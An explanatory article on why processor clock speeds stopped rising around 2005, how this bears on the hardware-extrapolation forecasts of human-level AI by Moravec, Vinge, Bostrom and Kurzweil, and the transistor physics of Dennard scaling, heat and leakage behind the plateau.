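# The end of clock-speed scaling and the hardware-based AI forecasts of the 2000s

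## What does "computer speed" mean, and why did its measures once rise together?

Clock-speed scaling was the long rise in the rate at which computer processors step through their work. Intel's 4004, released in 1971 as the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740,000 cycles per second, according to *CPU DB*, a Stanford University database of 790 commercial processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By 2005 a desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second. Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) onto each chip, and computation kept getting cheaper.

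The change matters to the history of artificial intelligence because several well-known forecasts of human-level AI extended a trend in computer power until it reached an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Many, but not all, used the trend in how many operations a fixed sum of money buys. Some arguments about what AI would do once it existed depended instead on machines finishing each step sooner. In 1995, hardly anyone had a practical reason to distinguish between these two measures.

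### One program that splits and one that does not

A processor keeps time by an electrical signal that ticks at a steady rate. Each tick is a cycle, and **clock speed** is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). Designs differ in how much they get done in a cycle. **Instructions per cycle** is the average number of elementary commands a processor completes in each one, so for a single processor:

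instructions per second = clock speed × instructions per cycle

A 2 GHz design that completes two instructions per cycle completes as many instructions per second as a 4 GHz design that completes one. For this reason, *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (Li, Parto and colleagues, 2025) warns against comparing different families of processor by clock rate alone, even though the clock sets the minimum time between steps.

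A hypothetical 4 GHz processor works like an assembly line. It can start one operation every cycle, but each operation takes four cycles to finish. It runs two programs. The first brightens four billion pixels in a photo archive, using one operation per pixel. No pixel depends on another, so the processor starts a new one every cycle and finishes in about a second. The second program performs an operation on a number, then repeats it on each result, for four billion rounds in total. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so every round takes the full four cycles and the program takes four seconds.

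**Latency** is the delay between starting an operation and getting its result, here one nanosecond (a billionth of a second). **Throughput** is the total number of operations the machine completes per second, including those that run at the same time, here four billion. **Serial speed** is the number of steps it completes per second when they must happen one after another, here one billion.

On a chip with four such processors, called cores, the photograph program gives each core a quarter of the pixels and finishes in a quarter of a second. The repeated operation still takes four seconds, with three cores idle. Doubling the original processor's clock speed would have halved both times. If the four-core chip sells for the same price as the old one, **price-performance**, the throughput that a fixed sum of money buys, has quadrupled, even though the second program runs no faster.

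The usual units of computer power, MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part), both measure throughput. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2012), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer design, lists throughput and latency separately for seven generations of Intel processor. The throughput figures are best cases.

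| Year | Chip | Transistors | Clock speed (MHz) | Throughput (MIPS) | Latency of a simple operation (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 80286 | 134,000 | 12.5 | 2 | 320 |
| 1985 | 80386 | 275,000 | 16 | 6 | 313 |
| 1989 | 80486 | 1.2 million | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 3.1 million | 66 | 132 | 76 |
| 1997 | Pentium Pro | 5.5 million | 200 | 600 | 50 |
| 2001 | Pentium 4 | 42 million | 1,500 | 4,500 | 15 |
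| 2010 | Core i7 (four cores) | 1.17 billion | 3,333 | 50,000 | 4 |

Over the 28 years, clock speed rose about 270-fold and throughput 25,000-fold, while latency improved 80-fold. A higher clock speed can overstate how much faster a chip is. The Pentium 4's clock ran seven and a half times as fast as the Pentium Pro's, but a simple operation took 22 cycles instead of 10, so it finished only about three times as fast. The textbook's rule of thumb for processors, memory, networks and disks is that throughput grows by at least the square of the improvement in latency.

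Most real programs mix both kinds of work. In the standard example, given in the 2026 edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, a tenth of a task is serial, so no number of cores can make the whole task run more than ten times faster.

### What Moore's law says, and what people made of it

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not any of these measures. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the most economical chips had about 50 components. He observed that this number was doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the pace, saying that "the new slope might approximate a doubling every two years" (quoted in Mollick 2006). The law is now usually stated as a doubling of transistor counts every two years.

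Popular versions of Moore's Law changed what doubles and how often. Chemeketa Community College's textbook page *Moore's Law* gives Moore's own version and then the one in common use, in which overall processing power doubles every 18 months. Netlib's lecture slide *Growth of Microprocessor Performance* still refers to transistors but gives a doubling time of 18 months. Other versions applied the doubling to clock speed.

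Accounts differ on where the 18-month figure came from. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* credits David House, an Intel executive who changed the figure around 1975 and never got Moore's formal agreement. Tom Halfhill, writing in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report (2004), describes it as a compromise between Moore's 12 months and his later 24, but doesn't name anyone responsible.

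The choice of doubling interval makes a large difference. Halfhill started from Moore's 50 components in 1965 and projected each version forward to 2004. Doubling every 24 months gives 37 million transistors, and every 18 months gives 3.3 billion. Intel's Pentium M of that year had 170 million, so the 24-month version was too low by a factor of about five and the 18-month version was too high by a factor of nearly twenty.

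Misquoting Moore's law in 1999 still gave a fairly accurate description of computer performance at the time, though. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that microprocessor performance, measured on a standard set of test programs, grew 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, which means it doubled every 20 months.

### Why the difference seemed not to matter

In those years the other measures grew at rates similar to that of performance. Clock speed grew by almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003, according to the same textbook. Gelsinger (2001), *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, a conference address by an Intel executive, found that the transistor count of Intel's leading chips had doubled every 1.96 years, or grown 42% a year. Conference slides by Thompson (2020) put the growth of microprocessor performance per dollar at 48% a year between 1994 and 2004. Over ten years, the slowest of these four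 trends produces about a 29-fold increase and the fastest about a 66-fold increase. Someone forecasting decades ahead in powers of ten could use any of them as the measure of computer speed and lose little accuracy.

The measures rose together because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic for a typical generation, which arrived every two or three years. Twice as many transistors fitted on a chip, and designers used the extra logic to get 1.4 times as much done per cycle. Smaller transistors also needed less energy, so the same amount of energy could power 2.8 times as many switching events. Doubling the number of transistors used up a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 1.4 allowed a faster clock at the same power, which engineers call Dennard scaling. Together, the gains in work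 per cycle and clock speed doubled performance.

Real chips of the 1990s relied more on clock speed than this simple scheme suggests. According to Gelsinger, clock speed rose about 50-fold over the decade as the smallest features on Intel's chips shrank from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of about 13 and chip design a factor of 4. Performance rose 75-fold, with design contributing a factor of 6.

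If performance rose 75-fold while the clock rose 50-fold, the work done per cycle grew only 1.5-fold. Multiplying that by design's 4-fold contribution to the clock gives design's 6-fold share of the performance gain, so the two sets of numbers are consistent. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound growth, the clock supplied about nine-tenths of the decade's gain in performance. Buyers could therefore use clock speed as a crude measure of a computer's performance.

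Designers got their 4-fold gain mainly by cutting each instruction into smaller stages, so that less had to happen between clock ticks. The Intel 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and one late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors around 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz, whereas they actually ran at over 3 GHz.

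The measures never rose exactly together. Hennessy and Patterson record that clock speed grew by less than 15% a year between 1978 and 1986, while performance grew by 25% a year. Memory speed was a second, lasting exception. Gelsinger noted that the delay in fetching data from main memory had stayed almost constant while the processor's clock speed rose 50-fold, so a fetch that once took as long as a few instructions had come to take as long as hundreds. Programs that spend their time waiting for data therefore sped up by much less than 50-fold. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reports that desktop performance lagged behind the 63-fold rise in clock speed from 1993 to 2005, and attributes the gap to growing overhead.

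### When clock speed stopped rising, and by how much it fell short

Li and colleagues plot the clock rates of commercially available processors over 29 years. The rates rise exponentially until 2005, in line with Moore's law. After that they rise only in small increments, and the paper rounds this plateau to 5 GHz.

Anton Ertl's table *CPU clock speed* (TU Wien) tracks the same change across successive manufacturing processes, which the industry labels by feature size in nanometres (nm). For each design, Ertl used the fastest chip made before its maker moved to the next process. From 500 nm down to 180 nm, clock speed roughly doubled with each new process. The Pentium 4 then rose from 2.0 GHz at 180 nm to 3.47 GHz at 130 nm and 3.8 GHz at 90 nm, but got no faster at 65 nm. AMD's competing chips slowed from 3.2 GHz at 90 nm to 3.1 GHz at 65 nm.

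Clock-speed growth faded over several years, so writers disagree about when it ended. Danowitz and colleagues say 2000, which looks too early, because the Pentium 4 more than doubled its clock speed after that. Hennessy and Patterson choose 2003. The top performers in their series ran at 3.2 GHz that year and 3.33 GHz in 2010, a rise of less than 1% a year. The electronics site Hackaday, summarising the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), gives 2004. A blog post, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, gives 2007. "Around 2005" is a reasonable middle estimate, and the exact year doesn't matter for forecasts that look decades ahead.

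By Thompson's figures, processor clock speeds rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, and would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018 at the same rate of growth. An actual chip in 2018 had six cores at 4 GHz, about a seventieth of the projected clock speed.

The gap has widened since. The top clock speed of AMD's desktop processors stayed at 5.7 GHz from 2022 to December 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. The 6 GHz in the title is a rumour about the next generation, and a second leaker disputes it. The rise from 3.8 GHz in 2005 to 5.7 GHz in 2026 is 50%, or about 2% a year. Even that overstates the improvement, since a modern processor often reaches its peak clock speed only while most of its cores are idle.

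Transistor counts have grown far more than clock speeds. In July 2026 AMD launched a family of server processors with up to 256 cores and 203 billion transistors (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). That is nearly 5,000 times as many transistors as the single-core Pentium 4 had in 2001, though the Pentium 4 was a much smaller and cheaper kind of product. The new processors' clock runs at a little over 5 GHz, between three and four times as fast as the Pentium 4's.

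Serial speed kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, though more slowly, because designers kept increasing the work done per cycle. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compares test results for programs that run as one sequence of steps. Mainstream chips became 28 times faster between 1996 and 2004 and about 4.6 times faster in the next eight years, or 21% a year, along a trend line drawn by eye. According to the 2026 edition of the textbook, performance on standard tests grew by 23% a year until 2011, by less than 12% a year until 2015 and by 9% a year since, so a doubling now takes eight years. Some of those scores include work that software automatically divided among several cores, so they overstate the gain in serial speed.

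According to *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025), likely sources of the recent improvement include larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip), quicker access to main memory and better prediction of which instruction will come next. These help programs that spend time waiting for data or whose next instruction is hard to predict. The repeated operation on a single number has neither problem, so its running time still depends on the clock speed and how many cycles each operation takes.

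## Which AI forecasts relied on hardware, and what did each extrapolate?

Forecasters who predicted human-level AI from hardware usually argued in three steps. They made a **brain-equivalence estimate**, a figure for the computing power it would take to match a human brain. They extended a trend in computer power until it reached that figure. Then they added an assumption about how soon programmers would learn to use such machines. Extending the trend is simple arithmetic:

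years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's power ÷ current computer's power)

A computer with a thousandth of the brain's power must double its power about ten times to match it, which takes ten years if power doubles annually and fifteen if it doubles every 18 months. Misjudging the brain's power by a factor of ten moves the date by only a little over three doublings, but an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

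None of the four best-known hardware forecasters, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, extrapolated clock speed itself, although Bostrom and Kurzweil both used the word "speed" for what they did extrapolate. The clock-speed plateau would have invalidated a forecast based on clock speed. It could also slow the progress predicted from another measure, such as price-performance, if faster clocks had been helping that measure to grow.

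### Moravec scales up from the eye

Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gave the most detailed calculation. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job, so he could count the instructions those programs used.

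About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

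The human brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at about 100,000 times that of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would have produced 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure, and at one doubling a year would have made the forecast date nearly seven years earlier.

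Moravec's figure also assumes very efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one.

Moravec checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, or one-thirtieth of a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. This is weak support, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. The comparison does show that Moravec counted work done in parallel, since Deep Blue reached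 its 3 million MIPS with 256 special-purpose chess chips working together, while its general-purpose processors managed about 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec extrapolated MIPS per $1,000, a measure of price-performance, which he plotted for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass his estimate of the brain's computing power within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

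Moravec says that a typical AI program in 1998 had 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of 100 million. Computers would reach that level in 2016 if power doubled every 12 months, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every 24 months. His forecast could therefore still hold if doubling slowed to the 18-month pace of the 1980s, but not if it slowed to the two-year pace of the decades before.

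Moravec expected smaller components to switch faster, but he also expected "multiprocessor chips with over 100,000 MIPS" within about a decade. His calculation did not require any single processor to reach a particular speed.

For software, Moravec assumed that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware. He pointed to robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He argued that AI had disappointed since 1960, despite enormous improvements in computers, because AI researchers hadn't received those improvements. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes AI budgets shrinking as fast as computing got cheaper, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout that period.

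That explains the stall fairly well but is much less convincing as evidence about the future. By Moravec's own account, the data on robot vision went no higher than about 10,000 MIPS. He extended the pattern to computers 10,000 times as powerful, and from vision to thinking in general.

### Vinge borrows the curve

Five years earlier, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a bolder prediction with less supporting calculation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail after it.

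Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He gave no unit for the improvement and no estimate of his own for the brain's computing power, but he did report estimates from a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

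He also thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He didn't say by how much, or how long that would take.

Vinge described how he might be wrong. If the brain was far more powerful than Moravec supposed, he wrote, "hardware performance curves" would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex machines. Clock speeds levelled off at about that time, but the throughput of new machines did not, so this was not the general levelling-off he had described.

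By then he had become warier of extrapolation, and in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computer-systems specialists not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". He offered four scenarios instead, three of them based on different futures for Moore's law. In the one where growth levels off, he thought some hardware would very likely keep improving while other kinds stopped. His examples of hardware that would keep improving were memory and signal-processing circuits, which consist of large, simple structures. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a disaster.

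### Bostrom says "processor speed" and means supercomputers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined Moore's law as a doubling of "processor speed" every eighteen months. Taken literally, this describes individual chips, and it stopped being true within a decade. But his calculation started from a whole supercomputer, the fastest of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Machines of that class contained thousands of processors.

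Bostrom used two brain estimates. The lower one was Moravec's 10¹⁴. For the higher one he counted signals between neurons, which pass through junctions called synapses:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded the estimate of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second to 10¹⁷ and treated it as an upper bound, because many neurons seem to be redundant. The 1997 supercomputer was six doublings short of the lower figure, and he predicted that the best machines would reach it between 2004 and 2008. For the upper figure, he gave 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months and 2024 if it doubled every 18. Those years fit the unrounded estimate, which was 17.3 doublings above the 1997 machine. The rounded number would have given 2014 and 2022.

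He expected leading AI laboratories to get computers with the necessary power up to ten years after the first supercomputer had it. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive value beyond about 2012, and both of his upper-bound dates were later than that.

In a note to the same paper, Bostrom addressed the ambiguity. He wrote that the difference between transistor density and chip speed hadn't mattered much because the two had risen together. He added that computing power might grow by other means in future, and proposed restating Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He had already proposed this in a draft dated December 1997 (Bostrom, 1997).

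Bostrom was more explicit in a postscript of August 2000, when clock speeds were still climbing. IBM had announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would get its power from massive parallelism instead of much faster processors. Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure for predicting superintelligence was the computing power that a sum such as $100 million could buy, "rather than how fast individual processors are", and that the two might diverge in the future.

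Bostrom assumed that researchers could create the software by copying the brain's methods of learning. He argued that they might not have to discover much, because the outer layer of the brain looks similar throughout and one region can often take over another's job. When scientists redirected the visual nerves of young ferrets, for example, the hearing region became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

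A postscript from 2005 adds a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power. The Blue Brain project planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer performing 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which implies a million columns, or ten billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had used in 1998, the estimate would be ten times larger.

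### Kurzweil extends calculations per dollar

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech and text recognition, popularised the hardware argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the method. Kurzweil plotted "speed (in instructions per second) per $1000" for 49 calculating machines built over the twentieth century. This is a measure of price-performance, although he called it speed. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

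His brain estimate, like Bostrom's upper bound, starts from connections between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010. For a $1,000 computer he gave both "around 2020" and "around the year 2023" in the same essay. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the threshold to 10¹⁶ and kept 2023. The formula in both works is:

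log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

For 2023 the right-hand side is 16.0. The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. If the doubling time stayed at about 14 months, the date would be 2026.

More importantly, for the years from 2000 onwards, the 2001 projection counts the kind of calculation that a neural network performs at each connection. Kurzweil expected these calculations to cost at least a hundred times less than an ordinary processor's, an advantage he estimated was worth about six years. The forecast therefore depended on both the historical trend continuing and cheap specialised hardware taking over brain-like work.

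The appendix also gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. Kurzweil's formula reaches that speed in about 2031, so a thousandfold increase in the target delays the date by only eight or nine years. He wrote in 2001 that errors of several powers of ten would shift his dates by relatively few years.

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and, like Bostrom, expected to get the software by studying the brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that engineers would largely have mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He still expected the $1,000 brain-scale computer around 2020, although clock speeds had been flat for several years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his better-known predictions that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a person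 can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

### How much of this rested on clock speed

A brain gets its computing power from doing many slow operations in parallel. Kurzweil estimated that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, making it about ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. Bostrom thought that a simulation could safely advance in steps of a millisecond, and a 1 GHz processor completes a million cycles in that time. Computers already had far more serial speed than they needed to imitate a brain in real time, but they lacked throughput, which extra processors could supply.

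All three numerical forecasts would therefore hold even if all the growth came from parallel machines, as long as throughput, or throughput per dollar, grew at the expected rate. Vinge's would too, insofar as he relied on Moravec's measure. Bostrom and Kurzweil expected parallel machines. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "massively parallel" in fifteen or twenty years. The processors would still have to exchange signals quickly enough, and Bostrom noted in 1998 that the number of connections between chips had been a bottleneck for neural-network hardware.

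It is harder to say whether price-performance could keep improving as quickly without faster clocks. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that every two years chips got twice as many transistors and also ran twice as fast, "providing an overall quadrupling of computational power". Without the speed gains, computational power would only double every two years, and the same progress would take twice as long. Kurzweil's quadrupling was already too high, since the 52% annual growth that Hennessy and Patterson measured is a factor of only 2.3 in two years.

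By 2005 Kurzweil was listing clock speed as a separate trend, one of several causes of better price-performance. It accounted for a smaller share of the improvement in his 2005 figures than in his 2001 figures. In the 2005 figures, the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, while the price of a transistor cycle, which also reflects the transistor's speed, halved every 1.1 years. Faster cycles therefore supplied about three-tenths of the improvement. If clock speeds had stopped rising in 2005 and nothing had replaced that gain, the 18 years of progress he expected by 2023 would have taken 26 years, until 2031. With clock speed's 2001 share, it would have taken 36 years, until 2041. Either delay would have been serious, but neither would have permanently prevented brain-scale hardware.

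Serial speed mattered much more to what these writers expected after human-level AI. Bostrom argued that if engineers doubled the hardware's speed after 18 months, the same AI "could think twice as fast". Vinge imagined a mind running a million times faster than its human keepers, but he used the phrase "clock speed" only to say that truly superhuman intelligence would involve more than a faster clock. Kurzweil's Singularity included scientists who think a thousand times faster than people. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky had based an argument for runaway progress on faster-thinking AI researchers.

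Parallel hardware can provide some of that acceleration. If each processor simulates a thousand neurons in turn, doubling the number of processors leaves each with 500, and the simulated brain can run up to twice as fast. Once every neuron has its own processor, only lower latency will make the simulated brain run faster.

| Forecast | What the author extended | Type of measure | Threshold (operations per second) | Predicted year | Would it hold with parallel growth alone? |
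|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Progress in computer hardware, no unit given | Unspecified | None given | 2005–2030, for superhuman intelligence | Yes, on Moravec's measure |
| Moravec, 1998 | MIPS per $1,000 | Price-performance | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Yes, at the same rate of growth |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower estimate | Power of the best supercomputer, described as "processor speed" | Throughput | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Yes, at the same rate of growth |
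| Bostrom, 1998, upper estimate | As above | Throughput | 10¹⁷ | 2015 or 2024 | Yes, at the same rate of growth |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Calculations per second per $1,000, described as "speed" | Price-performance | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 or 2023 | Yes, at the same rate of growth |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | As above | Price-performance | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | Yes, at the same rate of growth |
| Bostrom, 1998, after human-level AI | How fast an existing AI thinks | Serial speed | None given | Twice as fast after 18 months | Only until the work can't be divided further |

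## Why did processors stop getting faster around 2005?

Processors stopped getting faster because a faster clock would have produced more heat than manufacturers could remove at a reasonable cost. A transistor needs less energy to switch at a lower voltage, and from the mid-1990s each new generation of chips ran at a lower voltage than the last. In the early 2000s the voltage stopped falling at a little over 1 volt. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller and faster, but they could no longer run all of them at full speed without overheating the chip. Designers had also been raising clock speeds by dividing each instruction into shorter stages, and that method reached its limits at about the same time.

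### Dennard's rules

A transistor in a processor is a switch. Current flows through a short strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on the gate, an electrode above the channel and separated from it by a thin layer of insulation, turns the current on or off. Other transistors flip the switch by putting electric charge on the gate or taking it off, so the delay depends on how much charge the gate holds and how much current moves it.

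In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor by the same factor, k, and divides its voltages by k as well. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a university lecture, explains that the electrons therefore move as easily as before. The current falls by k. The other quantities follow:

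- Capacitance, the charge that the gate holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulation's thickness: (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
- Delay is capacitance × voltage ÷ current: (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
- Power per transistor is voltage × current: 1/k × 1/k = 1/k².
- The number of transistors per unit of area rises by k².

Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. With k = 1.4, a manufacturer could double the number of transistors on a chip and run them 1.4 times as fast with the same cooling fan. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calls these "very convenient scaling properties".

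### How much heat a faster clock makes

Every time a gate charges and discharges, the circuit turns a fixed amount of energy into heat. Half of it heats the transistors that deliver the charge, and the other half stays on the gate until the gate discharges. Kogge derives the power that a circuit uses for switching:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Activity is the average number of times a gate charges and discharges per clock cycle. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage both puts more charge on the gate and gives each unit of charge more energy.

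The next table applies the formula to one generation of shrinking with k = 1.4. Each number is a multiple of the previous generation's value, rounded.

| | Full Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock speed still rising | Voltage and clock speed both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Switching power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
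| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Power per unit of area** | **1** | **2** | **1.4** |

If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed rises, a 100-watt chip becomes a 200-watt chip after one generation and reaches 400 watts after two. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) finds the same fourfold rise after revising the 1974 rules for a constant voltage. Freezing the clock speed slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because the extra transistors still multiply the heat by 1.4 each generation.

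Chips had been getting hotter long before manufacturers became unable to lower the supply voltage further. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how manufacturers kept the voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just switched to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power of their predecessors. Clock speed also doubled with each generation, while Dennard's rules allowed it to rise by a factor of only 1.4. Between the mid-1980s and 2005, power per unit of area rose about 30-fold.

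Danowitz and colleagues calculate that the changes in size, voltage and clock speed between the Intel 80386 and the Pentium 4 should have raised power per unit of area 200-fold. Designers avoided most of that increase with energy-saving measures such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle parts of a chip. By 2005 these savings had stopped growing. The industry's 2007 roadmap put the practical ceiling at about 120 watts per processor because of the cost of packaging and cooling anything hotter.

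### Why the voltage got stuck

The obvious remedy was to keep lowering the supply voltage, but this slows a transistor unless its **threshold voltage**, the gate voltage at which it switches on, is lowered too. A transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

Under Dennard's rules, shrinking a transistor with a 1.4-volt supply and a 0.42-volt threshold would lower these voltages to 1.0 and 0.30 volts, leaving a gap of 0.70 volts between them. If the designer lowers the supply but leaves the threshold at 0.42 volts, the gap is only 0.58 volts. In the simple model Kogge uses, current varies with the square of the gap, so the transistor delivers 31% less current than planned and takes about 1.46 times as long to switch as planned. This cancels the 1.4-fold gain in speed from shrinking it.

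Lowering the threshold as well increases **leakage**, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. An energy barrier holds electrons back in this state, but a few always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Lowering the threshold lowers the barrier, which exponentially increases the number of electrons that can cross.

At room temperature, changing the current tenfold requires changing the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts (thousandths of a volt). *Energy-efficient transistors* (2021) calls this limit "Boltzmann Tyranny", after the physicist who described how heat spreads energy among particles. The limit depends on temperature, not the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. At 100 °C it rises to about 74 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more. According to Dennard and colleagues, changing the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts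 changes leakage tenfold in a hot chip.

In the example above, the threshold falls by 120 millivolts. That multiplies the leakage of an ideal transistor at room temperature by 100, and of a real one in a hot chip by about 16. If the chip uses 100 watts, including 1 watt of leakage, it will leak about 22 watts after one generation, allowing for the lower voltage and twice as many transistors. After a second generation it will leak more than 200 watts, over twice the power the whole chip originally used.

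Manufacturers lowered thresholds more gradually than this. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account by four Intel engineers, reports that each generation of transistors carried about 30% more current than the last and leaked about three times as much. Engineers could ignore the increase while leakage was tiny, but tripling over eight generations multiplies leakage by more than 6,000.

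Dennard had pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale. It became a practical limit with the 90 nm generation, which went into production in 2003. Dennard and colleagues concluded that high-performance chips of that generation, running at 1.0 to 1.2 volts, already had the best threshold voltage for their supply voltage. Lowering both voltages for the next generation would have increased total power for the same performance, because added leakage would have outweighed the saving in switching power. TU Wien's table of clock speeds shows Intel and AMD still releasing faster versions of their 130 nm chips long after the first 90 nm ones appeared, which is consistent with trouble at 90 nm.

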